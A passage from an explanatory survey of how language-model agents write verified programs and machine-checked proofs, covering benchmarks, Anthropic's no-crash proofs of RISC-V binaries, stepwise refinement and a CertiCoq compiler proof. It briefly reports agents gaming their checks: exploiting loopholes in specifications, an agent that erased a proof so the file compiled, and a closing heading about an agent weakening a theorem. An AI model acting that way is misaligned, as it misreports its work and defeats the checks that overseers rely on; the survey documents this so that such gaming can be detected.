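With retries, 9 per cent of accepted programs are still wrong, but the number of wrong programs that reach the user rises from 2 to 8 in every 100 tasks, because more tasks end with an accepted program. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is higher for difficult tasks. If p falls to 0.02 while e stays the same, it rises to half.

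The verifier rejects every wrong program only if the specification is correct and the model cannot change it. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, found defects in 16 of the 189 reference specifications in one published Lean benchmark and in 18 of 161 in another. Most of the defective specifications were too loose, so a pipeline could "solve" those problems with a wrong program, and more tries would make that more likely. Agents also find loopholes in the checking, which is why AxDafny compares the specification before and after the agent's run.

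A specification can also be impossible to prove, in which case p is zero and no number of tries helps. Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) found examples in *VeruSAGE* while testing agents on system software written in Rust and verified with Verus. One unfinished lemma in the Atmosphere operating system stated that if you drop the first element of a sequence, the rest does not contain that element. The sequence 1, 1 is a counterexample. After several rejected proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed adding the condition that the sequence has no duplicates. It proposed changes to five lemmas in that file, and the human experts confirmed all five. A pipeline that forbids changes to the specification would have used up its attempts on these lemmas. Allowing changes removes the protection that made retrying safe, so here somebody had to check the proposed changes.

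The formula for k tries also assumes that every task has the same p, which makes it too optimistic. Yang and colleagues ran a smaller model, o4-mini, three times on the same 100 tasks, and it solved 41, 39 and 39 per cent of them. If every task had had the same chance of success and the runs had been independent, 78 per cent of the tasks would have been solved at least once, but only 56 per cent were. A model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and retrying does little for either kind. A repair loop also differs from independent tries because each attempt starts from the last one's errors. That usually helps, but it can keep a model working on a program that was a bad choice from the start.

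### Testing claims before proving them

Proof attempts in Lean are expensive, and trying to prove a false claim wastes money. Feng and colleagues built LeetProof, a pipeline that tries to refute each claim before trying to prove it. It uses Velvet, which runs inside Lean and verifies programs with loops, and works in three stages.

A model turns an English description into a formal specification and about ten test cases. Random testing then searches for outputs that the specification allows but should not. In one example, the program had to decide whether an array is a rotated sorted array. The draft specification required only that an answer of "true" be correct. Testing found that it also allowed "false" for a sorted array, so a program that always returned "false" would have met the specification.

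*Code and invariants.* The model writes the program and its loop invariants. The pipeline runs the program on random inputs and checks every invariant before the loop and after each pass. When the researchers replaced an equals sign with a "less than" in one invariant, the test found a counterexample immediately. Random tests cheaply remove many bad invariants, but they can't show that an invariant is true or strong enough.

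Velvet states the program's correctness as separate Lean theorems. Automatic tools proved 14 of the 18 theorems in the rotated-array example. An agent works on the rest, breaking them into smaller theorems where necessary.

To measure how much the stages help, the researchers tested LeetProof on 50 LeetCode problems, using GPT-5.2 and a budget of $5 per problem. LeetProof produced a fully proved program for 28 problems, while the same model, asked to write Lean code and its proof directly, did so for 17. Both methods started from the same specifications, and the budget excluded the cost of writing them. Fifteen of the problems had also been used to develop the pipeline. On the other 35, LeetProof solved 23 and the direct method solved 16. In a repeat on 25 problems with Claude Opus 4.6, LeetProof solved 10 and the direct method solved 7, so the advantage looks real but its size is uncertain.

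LeetProof left 18 programs with incomplete proofs, and Harmonic's Aristotle later completed all of them, so the programs were correct and the pipeline had only reached its spending limit. Direct synthesis left 30 incomplete, of which Aristotle completed 23. But LeetProof's stages did not always help. Four problems were fully proved only with direct synthesis. One of them was to reverse only the letters in a string. A recursive program for this is easy to prove correct, but LeetProof wrote a loop with two moving positions, which needs a complicated invariant.

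### Choosing a program that is easy to prove

The difficulty in that last case is general. Two correct programs for the same task can need very different proofs, and a pipeline that writes the program first may produce one that is hard to prove correct.

*P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with programs that find the largest element of a list. A recursive program returns the only element of a one-element list and, for a longer list, the larger of the first element and the maximum of the rest. The proof has the same structure, in that if the answer for the rest of the list is right, so is the answer for the whole list. Another program goes through the list keeping a running maximum. It is shorter, but the claim to be proved covers only the result for the whole list, not the running maximum partway through. The proof therefore needs a more general lemma that covers any starting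 value, which serves the same purpose as the loop invariant did in Dafny. Nothing in the specification points to this lemma, so a model that has already committed to the shorter program must either find the lemma or start again.

P³ plans the program and the proof together. The agent sketches several candidate plans, each with an outline of the program, the property that will connect it to the specification, the structure of the proof and any extra lemmas. It chooses the plan that seems to need the least proving, then writes the program and proof to fit it. If a step fails, the agent repairs that step. If the repair would need an algorithm or lemma that the plan doesn't contain, the agent changes the plan.

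The researchers compared this with three other ways of running the same agents. Verina is a set of 189 textbook problems, AlgoVeri has 77 classical algorithms, and the third benchmark takes its tasks from 108 open-source libraries. These are the percentages solved with Claude Opus 4.7, with one run per task, limited to $30 and three hours.

| Benchmark | No set method | Program first, then proof | Plan for the program only | Joint plan |
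|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 68.8 | 68.3 | 69.8 | 74.6 |
| AlgoVeri | 39.0 | 40.3 | 44.8 | 48.1 |
| Libraries | 13.9 | 17.6 | 13.9 | 22.2 |

Joint planning did best on all three benchmarks, and did so with three other models too, by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of the first two methods. On the libraries, planning only the program was no better than having no set method, probably because theorems about a library often concern several functions at once, and functions that each look sensible alone can be awkward to connect in a proof. Joint planning also cut the cost of the most expensive quarter of the tasks by up to 40 per cent. Li and colleagues told every agent which algorithm or running time to aim for, because some would otherwise have met the specifications with programs far too slow to use.

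A cruder way to avoid a bad choice is to write several programs and see which one verifies. Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, did this for 73 tasks in Why3, a verifier that works much like Dafny. For each task, a model wrote four programs, one for each combination of arrays or lists with loops or recursion. Of the 292 programs, 96 verified at once, and the total rose to 154 after two rounds of repair. At least one version verified for 49 of the tasks, compared with 44 for the best single style. Writing four times as many programs therefore gained five tasks, so the method works better as a fallback than as a substitute for planning.

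### Handing whole lemmas to a general coding agent

LeetProof and P³ prescribe how the model should work. Other researchers have given an ordinary coding agent little instruction beyond the statement to prove, and this has worked well with capable models.

Yang and colleagues compared two ways of generating proofs on 849 proof tasks from verified Rust systems. Their structured system chose a specialised agent for each step, such as one for induction or one for arithmetic. They compared it with a general command-line agent that had a one-paragraph prompt and access to Verus, the Verus standard library and a script that detects cheating. The structured system raised o4-mini's success rate from 17 to 41 per cent and GPT-5's from 50 to 55, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 81 to 67. The researchers suspect that Sonnet was slowed down by having to fix one error at a time, as the structured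 system required. On one task, Sonnet needed ten such steps and overran the 20-minute limit, whereas without the structured system it added 53 lines in its first attempt and finished within three.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) took this further with Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.7. They used Iris, a large Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They deleted the proof of each lemma in its four core modules and asked the agent to write a new one. After each failure, Aria, the program surrounding the agent, returned the failing line, Rocq's error message and the remaining proof goal. The agent could retry up to 30 times in the same conversation.

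The pipeline proved all 4,257 lemmas in about 380 hours without supervision. About 79 per cent needed no retry, and the worst case needed 28. The slowest lemma took 4.7 hours. The same setup proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries and all 318 in a library on regular languages, where earlier systems had proved about one in eight.

Iris has been public for years, so the original proofs may have been in the model's training data. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial one-liners, the new proofs differ from the published ones. The agent also proved all 72 lemmas they tried from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean, which had no existing Lean proofs. Memorization therefore probably doesn't explain the result. The more serious limitation is that people had already chosen the definitions, the lemmas and their order, and every lemma was known to be provable. The Lean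 files also split the material into 72 lemmas, compared with 49 in the Rocq version, and the agent proved 90 per cent at the first attempt, compared with 76 per cent in Rocq. The change of proof assistant may explain some of that difference, but the smaller steps probably helped.

Agents do less well on theorems that a tool has generated from a program. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on 200 such theorems about C programs, chosen for their length. With GPT-6 Sol, the agent proved 120, or 60 per cent, at about 8 cents each. AutoRocq, an earlier agent with a more restricted routine, proved 94 with the same model at twice the cost. The 60 per cent is not comparable with Aria's perfect score, because nobody knows how many of the 200 can be proved at all, and each attempt was limited to 30 minutes and a modest number of tokens.

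The experiment's more useful finding is that repairing failed proofs worked better than starting over. In one example, the agent had to prove a property of array elements up to and including position i, but the loop invariant covered only those before i. Its first proof applied the invariant directly, which left a goal in Rocq that could not be proved. The agent kept the opening of the proof, added a separate case for position i, and completed the rest. When the researchers made it start from scratch after every failed edit, the number of proofs fell from 120 to 81 and the cost more than doubled.

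### Proving what exists and writing everything

These success rates measure quite different amounts of work. The table sorts them by what the pipeline had at the start.

| System and tasks | Supplied in advance | Left to the model | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aria, Iris | Definitions and lemma statements | Proofs | 100% |
| AxDafny, DafnyBench | Specification and code | Invariants and assertions | 93% |
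| General agent with Sonnet 4.5, Rust systems | Specification, code and helper lemmas | Proofs | 81% |
| ProofCoder, C programs | Generated theorems | Proofs | 60% |
| P³, textbook problems | Specification | Code and proof | 72–77% |
| AxDafny, contest problems | Specification | Code and proof | 56% |
| P³, libraries | Specifications of several linked functions | Code and proofs | 16–22% |
| Four program styles in Why3 | English description and examples | Specification, code and proof | 67% |
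| LeetProof, LeetCode problems | English description | Specification, code and proof | 56% |

The budgets and the difficulty vary too much for a ranking. AxDafny offers the fairest comparison because it used the same loop with GPT-5.5 throughout. The loop completed 85 to 89 per cent of the proofs for existing code and 56 per cent of the contest problems, but the contest problems were also harder.

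In the last two rows, "completed" also has a weaker meaning because the model wrote the specification. The proof shows only that the code matches the model's interpretation of the description. Yu and Martins checked their specifications only against the examples that came with each task, and say that this does not prove the specifications match the English. Feng and colleagues compared LeetProof's specifications with reference versions for 188 other problems and judged five to be wrong or too strict. That is a very low error rate, but the problems were short and mostly had unambiguous answers. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pre-QED* that the bottleneck for agents is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it. Pipelines that prove only the absence of crashes avoid much of this problem because they use one standard property for every program.

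### Where success falls as programs grow

The Rust study shows most clearly how pipelines perform outside textbook problems. Each task was one function or lemma and everything it depended on. The average file had 947 lines, compared with 32 in an earlier set of small Verus programs. Loops, which dominate the small benchmarks, were rare. The table shows Sonnet 4.5's results by project.

| Project | Average lines per task | Proved |
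|---|---|---|
| Memory allocator | 81 | 90% |
| Anvil, library of temporal logic | 84 | 100% |
| Node Replication, shared data structures | 99 | 100% |
| Vest, parser | 99 | 100% |
| IronKV, distributed storage | 414 | 84% |
| Persistent-memory storage | 538 | 78% |
| NRKernel, page table | 1,190 | 74% |
| Atmosphere, operating system | 1,302 | 83% |
| Anvil, cluster controller | 4,016 | 37% |

Size is only part of the difficulty, as Atmosphere shows. Many of the failures on the cluster controller occurred because the proof needed an invariant stronger than the claim itself. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step, and the claim is that it never equals 5. The claim is true, but it can't be proved one step at a time, because a counter at 3 satisfies it and the next step gives 5. The proof has to establish the stronger claim that the counter is always even.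 Finding such an invariant is hard for a controller with thousands of lines of specification, and Sonnet 4.5 often failed to find it. In the page-table project, it had trouble with definitions that the developers had deliberately hidden from other modules. It tended to keep trying to access them when the available lemmas about them were enough.

Theorems generated from C code can also be hard to prove when the property they state is obvious from the code. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop in the Linux kernel that moves a pointer forward by two on each pass. The pointer clearly never falls behind its starting place, but the generated theorem fills some 25 lines with details of memory addresses and integer sizes, and earlier agents got lost in them. Two small helper lemmas about addresses make the proof short,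 but the idea for them comes from reading the program. An agent that reads the source code and proposes such lemmas outperformed two earlier agents by 27 to 52 per cent.

The Rust study used models from 2025, so its percentages are probably out of date. Later results suggest that long individual proofs have become less of an obstacle, since Opus 4.7 wrote proofs of more than 200 lines for Iris. Yet the same model, under P³, completed only 22 per cent of the library tasks. These contain nearly five functions and five theorems on average, and a task counts as solved only if every part is completed. One task, based on a tool for running commands on remote machines, requires that looking up a setting returns it unchanged and that a high-priority setting overrides a low-priority one. If five theorems were independent and P³ proved each at its 74.6 per cent success rate on the textbook problems,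 it would prove all five 23 per cent of the time. The theorems are not independent, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows how a respectable success rate on single functions can become a poor one on a small library.

In a whole project, the agent must also find the code relevant to its task. Yang and colleagues had collected each task's dependencies into one file. When they instead gave Sonnet 4.5 the full IronKV project, it still proved all three functions they tried, at about twice the cost. In Atmosphere, which has more than 150 files, it proved one of two. The other attempt ran for an hour and cost over $40 before hitting a usage limit, although the agent had proved the same function when everything was in one file.

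None of these experiments required an agent to divide a large system into functions and lemmas with the right specifications, and Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that agents do this well. One of their smaller tests suggests how much the division matters. Atmosphere's developers had left 17 functions with proofs that were mostly written but still assumed a fact or two. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of the proofs when it started from those drafts, but only six when it started from an empty proof.

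## Proving one standard property across many libraries

The pipelines described so far needed a new specification for every program. The postconditions of `Largest` don't apply to an image decoder, so a team that wants to verify a hundred libraries has to work out what each one should do. But they all share the requirement that no input should make them crash.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project built on this requirement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with Theorem, a formal verification start-up. Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls into a library, and the work took a few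 weeks.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzz test feeds a library semi-random data and watches for crashes. It needs a harness, a short program that turns raw bytes into a call to the library. The libraries in this project all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs such tests on open-source software, so harnesses for them already existed. For a C version of the array maximum, a harness could look like this:

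```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  size_t n = size / sizeof(int);
  if (n == 0) return 0;
  int *a = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
  if (a == NULL) return 0;
  memcpy(a, data, n * sizeof(int));
  int m = largest(a, n);
  free(a);
  return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different contents in `data`, but it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

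The project turned each harness into a theorem stating that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as reading past the end of an array) or a failed assertion. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the conversion from harness to specification as automatic. Claude then wrote the proof, and Rocq's kernel checked it.

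A harness is a good starting point because it already contains most of what a specification needs. It determines which functions run, in what order, and with what arguments, so nobody has to write a precondition. The required outcome is the same for every harness.

### A proof about machine code

The theorems are about the compiled program rather than the C source, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct, which was one of the larger assumptions in seL4's original proof. They depend instead on a model of a processor that runs RISC-V, an open instruction set. The model defines what each instruction does to memory and to the registers (the processor's small, fast storage slots). The proof also relies on a model of how Linux responds to the program's requests.

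The loop in `largest` might compile to five RISC-V instructions. Register `a0` holds the address of the current element, `a1` the address just past the last element, and `a2` the running maximum.

```
loop: lw   t0, 0(a0)      # load the current element
      bge  a2, t0, skip   # keep the maximum if it is at least as large
      mv   a2, t0         # otherwise replace it
skip: addi a0, a0, 4      # move on by four bytes, the size of an int
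      bne  a0, a1, loop   # repeat until the end
```

Only the first instruction accesses memory, so only it could go wrong. As in Dafny, the proof needs an invariant. Here it is enough that `a0` holds the address of an array element at the start of each pass, which makes the load safe. The invariant holds on entry because the harness returns early if the array is empty. After the addition, `a0` either points to the next element or equals `a1`, in which case the loop ends. The loop eventually ends because the distance between `a0` and `a1` shrinks on each pass.

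The invariant does not include `a2`, so the same proof works whether the running maximum starts at the first element or at 0. The faulty program that returns 0 for −4 and −2 therefore has a valid no-crash proof. Omitting the result makes the proof easier, but it also means the theorem establishes little about whether the answer is right.

Real libraries need far more than one invariant. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a binary of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. The project produced about 180 million lines in all, or about 750,000 per entry point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines, so the two may be counting different things. No one is going to read that many lines of proof, and no one needs to as long as the checker is sound and somebody has read the theorem and the models it depends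 on.

### What happens when a proof fails

Suppose the programmer had written `i <= n` in the C loop instead of `i < n`. The address in `a1` would then be one element too far along, and on the last pass `a0` would point just beyond the array. The load would read outside the array, so Claude couldn't prove that it is safe. The failed proof step would show which instruction is unsafe and under what conditions. Claude could then fix the source, recompile it and restart the proof on the new binary.

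A fuzzer that checks memory accesses would find this bug at once, since every non-empty array triggers it. It is much less likely to find a bug triggered only by one particular sequence of forty bytes. A proof must cover every input, including that sequence, so it cannot succeed until someone has removed the bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

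As with Dafny, a proof can fail even when the program is correct. The quickest way to confirm that the program has a bug is to find an input that crashes the real program.

The patches also need more scrutiny than the proofs. A parser that rejects every file without reading it never crashes, so a "fix" that disables half of a library's functions satisfies the no-crash theorem and makes it easier to prove. The library's ordinary tests give some protection against this, and a maintainer's review of the patch gives more. Even a good patch protects only the people who install it, because the theorem doesn't cover the earlier release, which still has the bug. This problem doesn't arise for targets that needed no changes, and EconoTimes lists their proofs among the materials being published.

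### Spreading the human work over many programs

People still had to choose the property, build the machine model and review the whole setup. None of this depends on whether the library reads XML or decompresses images, so they could do it once for all 239 entry points.

Anthropic's page names 15 authors. If all of them had worked full time for four weeks, the project would have taken roughly 300 working days, or about a day and a quarter per entry point. The true figure is probably higher, because this leaves out any earlier work on the tools. If each entry point had needed its own specification, and a person had taken ten days to settle each one, that would have added 2,390 days, about eight times the estimate for the entire project. Neither better provers nor more libraries would reduce this added work.

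Sharing the RISC-V model also has a drawback, because an error in one instruction could undermine every theorem about a program that uses that instruction. But there is only one model to check, and it is worth checking thoroughly. The materials being published include trusted components that were not public before, and Anthropic has invited outsiders to verify the work.

Theorem Labs had already applied the same idea to a different kind of task, translating Rocq code into Lean. Its *lf-lean* describes rocq-dove, a tool that takes any Rocq source, generates a theorem that every valid translation must satisfy, and grades a model's translations and proofs against that theorem. People write the generator once, and it produces a different specification for each piece of code. Theorem Labs argues that this approach extends well beyond translation, because many new features in a large codebase are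 transformations of existing features that preserve their meaning. The correctness of the new version then follows from a specification that already exists.

Deriving a specification from existing code works as long as that code is an acceptable standard. A faithful translation reproduces the original's bugs, and a new feature has no original to derive a specification from. The no-crash property avoids both problems, but only because it is a weak requirement.

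### Asking for more than the absence of crashes

Failed assertions count as failures in these theorems, so a harness that checks its results yields a stronger theorem with the same machinery. For the array maximum, a programmer could add this line after the call to `largest`:

```
for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++) assert(a[i] <= m);
```

The theorem now covers the first postcondition of the Dafny version, which the faulty program also meets. A second check, that `m` occurs in the array, would expose the bug. But someone has to think of both checks and write them for this one function, so each program again needs its own specification.

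A published standard can replace part of that work. The project included a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. Experts had agreed on the requirements long before, and in principle the same formal version of the standard could be used in proofs about other zlib implementations.

Python has no such document. Andrews and Zhang (2026) write in *Formalizing CPython* that "Python" in practice means whatever is done by CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. In another part of the Anthropic project, Claude generated an interpreter for a subset of Python and a proof in Verus that it follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour. To test how well that description matched CPython, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed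 for 99.95 per cent of the programs and differed for roughly 850. OpenNET describes the differences as known edge cases. The figure is encouraging, though it depends on which programs the generator tends to write.

At the other extreme, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the security protocol behind the Signal messaging app, also at the level of machine code. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes secret again some time after a theft. Proving that a library never crashes establishes neither property, because it could leak every message without crashing.

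Autonomous agents wrote the proofs for libsignal, about 6.5 million lines of Lean. An agent working under human guidance wrote the specifications. A reader has to trust the specifications and the processor model, which total about 26,000 lines. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but still more than most people could review carefully in a few days. The processor model could be reused for other programs, but the definitions of Signal's security goals are of little use outside secure messaging.

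### Where the guarantee stops

Each theorem covers only the parts of a library that its harness reaches, and only the ways the harness calls them. The harness above returns early when there are no elements, so the no-crash theorem remains true even though `largest` fails on an empty array. If another program calls it with one, the machine code reads an element that doesn't exist, steps past the end address and keeps going through memory. The early return acts as an overly strict precondition, the problem described in the discussion of specifications, and is easy to miss because it looks like ordinary test code.

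The 239 entry points are also a small part of what there is to cover. Anthropic uses about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz repositories for its own tests of how well models can crash software. Compared with that set, the project reached about 12 per cent of the libraries and 3 per cent of the entry points. Claude could not prove some other targets, so the 239 figure is not a success rate. The published materials include the specifications for those targets so that other teams can try them.

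The remaining limits come from the model:

- *One thread.* A program with several threads does several things at once, and it may crash only when two of them touch the same data in an unlucky order. The theorems say nothing about such cases.
- *Static linking.* The compiled file contains all the code it needs. Many programs instead load shared libraries when they start, and these may be different versions from the ones in the proof.
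- *Bounded resources.* Inputs must be under 64 MB, and the program has a fixed memory budget. A counter that overflows only after four gigabytes of data lies outside the theorem.
- *Ideal hardware.* The proof assumes that the processor behaves exactly as the model prescribes.
- *RISC-V only.* Most servers and laptops use other processors.

The last of these, the processor architecture, may matter most to users. Compiling the same C source for a different architecture produces different instructions and possibly different compiler bugs, so each architecture needs its own model and proofs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about an entire Linux process that runs a 64-bit x86 program, including the standard C library linked into it. Leip calls x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V, but x86 is far more common.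 The project combines language models with expert human guidance and again aims to produce a reusable framework. The libsignal proofs use AArch64, the instruction set of most phones.

### Letting agents choose what to verify

In the Anthropic project, people chose the property. Lean Squad (April 2026), by Don Syme, the designer of the programming language F#, lets agents choose what to verify and aims for close to zero human labour. This is attractive for code that nobody would otherwise have paid to verify, where even a modest theorem is a gain. But the agents then also decide whether the property is worth proving and whether the formal model in the proof behaves like the real code, and a proof checker can't judge either.

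Loosely supervised runs do find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a run in which Boris Cherny, who leads development of Anthropic's coding agent, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed fixes for bugs and race conditions. They welcome the result but point out that such a run doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. A bug report is easy to confirm by running the program, but a theorem about an agent's model of the program applies to the program itself only as far as the model matches it.

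The CPython project by Andrews and Zhang illustrates why a faithful model of C code must reproduce the limits of C's arithmetic. One of the functions that their agents copied into Lean calculates how many numbers a Python range contains. With a step of 1, the answer is the upper end minus the lower end. Lean's whole numbers have no size limit, so a model that subtracts them is always right. The C code uses 64-bit numbers, and a range from the smallest signed value to the largest has length 2⁶⁴ − 1, which does not fit into a signed 64-bit number. CPython therefore calculates the length with unsigned numbers, which can hold it. If its developers had forgotten to do this, the simple model would have hidden the bug, and an agent could have proved the faulty function correct. The agents' version imitates C's unsigned arithmetic, including the way it wraps around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1.

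To catch careless copies, the agents test each one against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent, which did not write the copy, must then approve the work. By November 2026 this process had accepted 4,071 functions, and the project as a whole had covered 16 per cent of CPython. The project had also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The tests make a serious mismatch unlikely, but a copy could still differ from the original on a rare input they missed.

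Working on compiled code avoids much of this risk. The RISC-V model describes the processor, and the proof uses the program's actual instruction file, so no agent has to rewrite the program and risk a mistake. The CPython project needs a new copy of each of its 4,071 functions, and any copy could contain a mistake.

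## Refining code and proof step by step under a person's direction

The pipelines described so far produce a finished program or proof, which a person then accepts or rejects. Stepwise refinement lets a person take part earlier. It turns a specification into code through small steps that each preserve correctness, so a mistake shows up at the step that introduces it. Edsger Dijkstra, Carroll Morgan and others developed the method long before language models existed, but carrying out every step by hand was laborious.

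### One refinement step

The usual notation is `{P} S {Q}`, which means that if P holds before the code S runs, Q holds afterwards. For the array maximum, the starting point is a specification with S still unwritten:

```
{ a.Length > 0 }  S  { m is the largest of all a.Length elements }
```

One refinement rule, called composition, splits S into two parts, provided that someone supplies a condition to hold between them. A good choice is "`m` is the largest of the first `k` elements, and `k` is between 1 and `a.Length`". With `inv` as its name, the step gives two smaller specifications:

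```
{ a.Length > 0 }  S1  { inv }
{ inv }           S2  { m is the largest of all a.Length elements }
```

Suppose someone now proposes `m := a[0]; k := 1` for S1. The assignment rule requires replacing `m` with `a[0]` and `k` with 1 in `inv`, then proving that the result follows from the precondition. The result is "`a[0]` is the largest of the first 1 elements, and 1 is between 1 and `a.Length`", which does follow. With `m := 0`, the condition would be that 0 is the largest of the first 1 elements, which doesn't follow, so the prover would reject the line before anyone had written the loop. Next, S2 becomes a loop with `inv` as its invariant, and the refinement continues until only simple statements are left.

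Dafny makes essentially the same checks, but on a finished method. In step-by-step refinement, the invariant comes first and the code follows from it, and a failed check concerns only a line or two.

### Dividing the steps between person, model and prover

*Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement* (Cai, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM4PR, a system that automates most of this process. A version of GPT-4 chooses a refinement rule and writes the code or condition that the rule needs. LLM4PR works out what must be true for the step to be valid, and automatic provers check it. If the check fails, LLM4PR returns the error to the model, which tries again. After repeated failures, LLM4PR goes back one step and prompts the model for a different rule.

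One LLM4PR example is a program for square roots. GPT-4 on its own searched for the root of N between 0 and N, which is wrong for numbers below 1, since the root of 0.25 is 0.5. LLM4PR starts from a specification that requires two numbers x and y with x² ≤ N < y² and y at most e above x. The model first split off the condition x² ≤ N < y² and proposed x = 0 and y = N + 1, which the provers accepted. They would have rejected y = N, because N < N² is false for 0.25. The same condition then served as the invariant of a loop that keeps halving the gap between x and y.

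In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues left much more of the work to the person. The model fills in only the last statements, such as `m := a[k]`, and the verifier KeY checks them.

| Decision | LLM4PR | Karlsruhe study |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Person writes or checks it | Person |
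| Choice of refinement rule | Model | Person |
| Intermediate conditions and invariants | Model | Person |
| Individual statements | Model | Model |
| Check of each step | Automatic provers and Coq | KeY |

LLM4PR produced programs that passed all tests for 150 of 157 short problems, both with the standard tests and with a set more than 80 times as large. When GPT-4 worked from the same formal specifications without refinement, its programs passed for 148 problems with the standard tests and 142 with the larger set. People checked all of GPT-4's translations of the problem descriptions into specifications, and only 115 of the 157 were correct. LLM4PR accepted some loops without a proof that they terminate.

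In the Karlsruhe study, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code that KeY could verify in 79 per cent of attempts at 57 small tasks. The other three models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, reached 67 to 72 per cent, and a conventional synthesis tool solved 11 per cent of the tasks. The models had one attempt at a time and saw no error messages, which may help explain why their rates look low for tasks of a few lines. Of the failures, 41 per cent were empty answers and another 14 per cent were correct programs that KeY could not verify.

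Repeating the request rarely helped. On 79 per cent of the tasks, Claude either succeeded in all ten runs or failed in all ten. Changing the model could help more. On three tasks from a list's `push` method, Claude failed all 30 attempts and Gemini succeeded in all 30.

The Karlsruhe division saves the person the easiest part of the work, because the conditions before and after a statement often nearly determine it. The person still has to find the invariants, the task that took most of the labour in seL4's proof. In larger projects with recent agents, the division is closer to LLM4PR's, with the model proposing most steps and the person directing it.

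### An expert directs a compiler proof

The best-documented example is the compiler proof from early 2026 mentioned in the opening section. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, proved one stage of the CertiCoq compiler correct. This stage names every intermediate result, so that `f(g(x))` becomes `let r = g(x) in f(r)`. The proof shows that the rewritten program gives the same result as the original.

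Paraskevopoulou and a colleague had already proved a related stage correct by hand, so a close template existed. That proof took several months, partly because they had to invent the proof technique. They had left applying the technique to this second stage as future work.

Paraskevopoulou first asked the agent to finish a partial proof of about 1,200 lines, which a person had abandoned months earlier because of its complexity. The agent made some progress, then stalled and kept trying variations of the same failed ideas. Paraskevopoulou started over from scratch and told the agent to follow the structure of the completed proof. The work then went through three phases.

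1. *Statements and outline.* The agent wrote the theorem statements and set out the 13 cases of the main proof. Its first version of the main theorem was too narrow. The theorem has to hold whatever code comes next, because each piece of a program passes its result on to the following piece. The agent corrected the statement after Paraskevopoulou pointed this out.
2. *One case at a time.* The agent sketched each case and marked the gaps with `admit`, a Rocq command that lets an unproved step pass for the time being. It then filled the gaps inside the cases before proving the helper lemmas. The last two gaps rested on a false assumption, that two variables could never have the same name. The agent repaired the proof by treating equal names as a separate case.
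3. *The remaining files.* Two of the three other parts went smoothly. The third was conceptually the simplest, but the agent copied the old proof wholesale and tried to fix the errors one by one. Paraskevopoulou ended this by correcting two tactics, the individual commands of a Rocq proof, by hand. These were the only two fixed by hand in the whole proof.

| Part of the proof | Lines in the template | Lines in the new proof | Prompts | Compilations |
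|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main theorem | 2,243 | 4,755 | 59 | 515 |
| Results don't depend on the choice of new names | 1,860 | 1,914 | 13 | 141 |
| The runnable code matches its formal description | 763 | 864 | 15 | 132 |
| Whole-program theorems | 428 | 250 | 6 | 28 |

The finished proof has 7,783 lines. Paraskevopoulou sent 114 prompts in all, 21 of which the table doesn't assign to any one part. The simplest part, in the third row, needed the most compilations per line. Paraskevopoulou suspects the prompt caused this, because it asked for a "similar file" and did not tell the agent to adapt the proof.

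Many of the prompts only named the next task or told the agent to continue. Others corrected it, as in "It compiled because you erased the proof." A few contained mathematics. In one case, the agent was using increasingly complicated constructions to work around possible duplicates in a list of variables. Paraskevopoulou told it to abandon them, proposed proving that equal variables always hold equal values, and asked it to check whether this would work before starting.

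### The theorem that the agent weakened

The proof was also supposed to cover programs that never stop, such as servers. Verified compilers often handle these with "fuel", a counter that goes down with each step of execution. Suppose the compiled program always uses at least as much fuel as the source program. If the source program runs out of fuel no matter how much it is given, then the compiled program does too, so both run forever.

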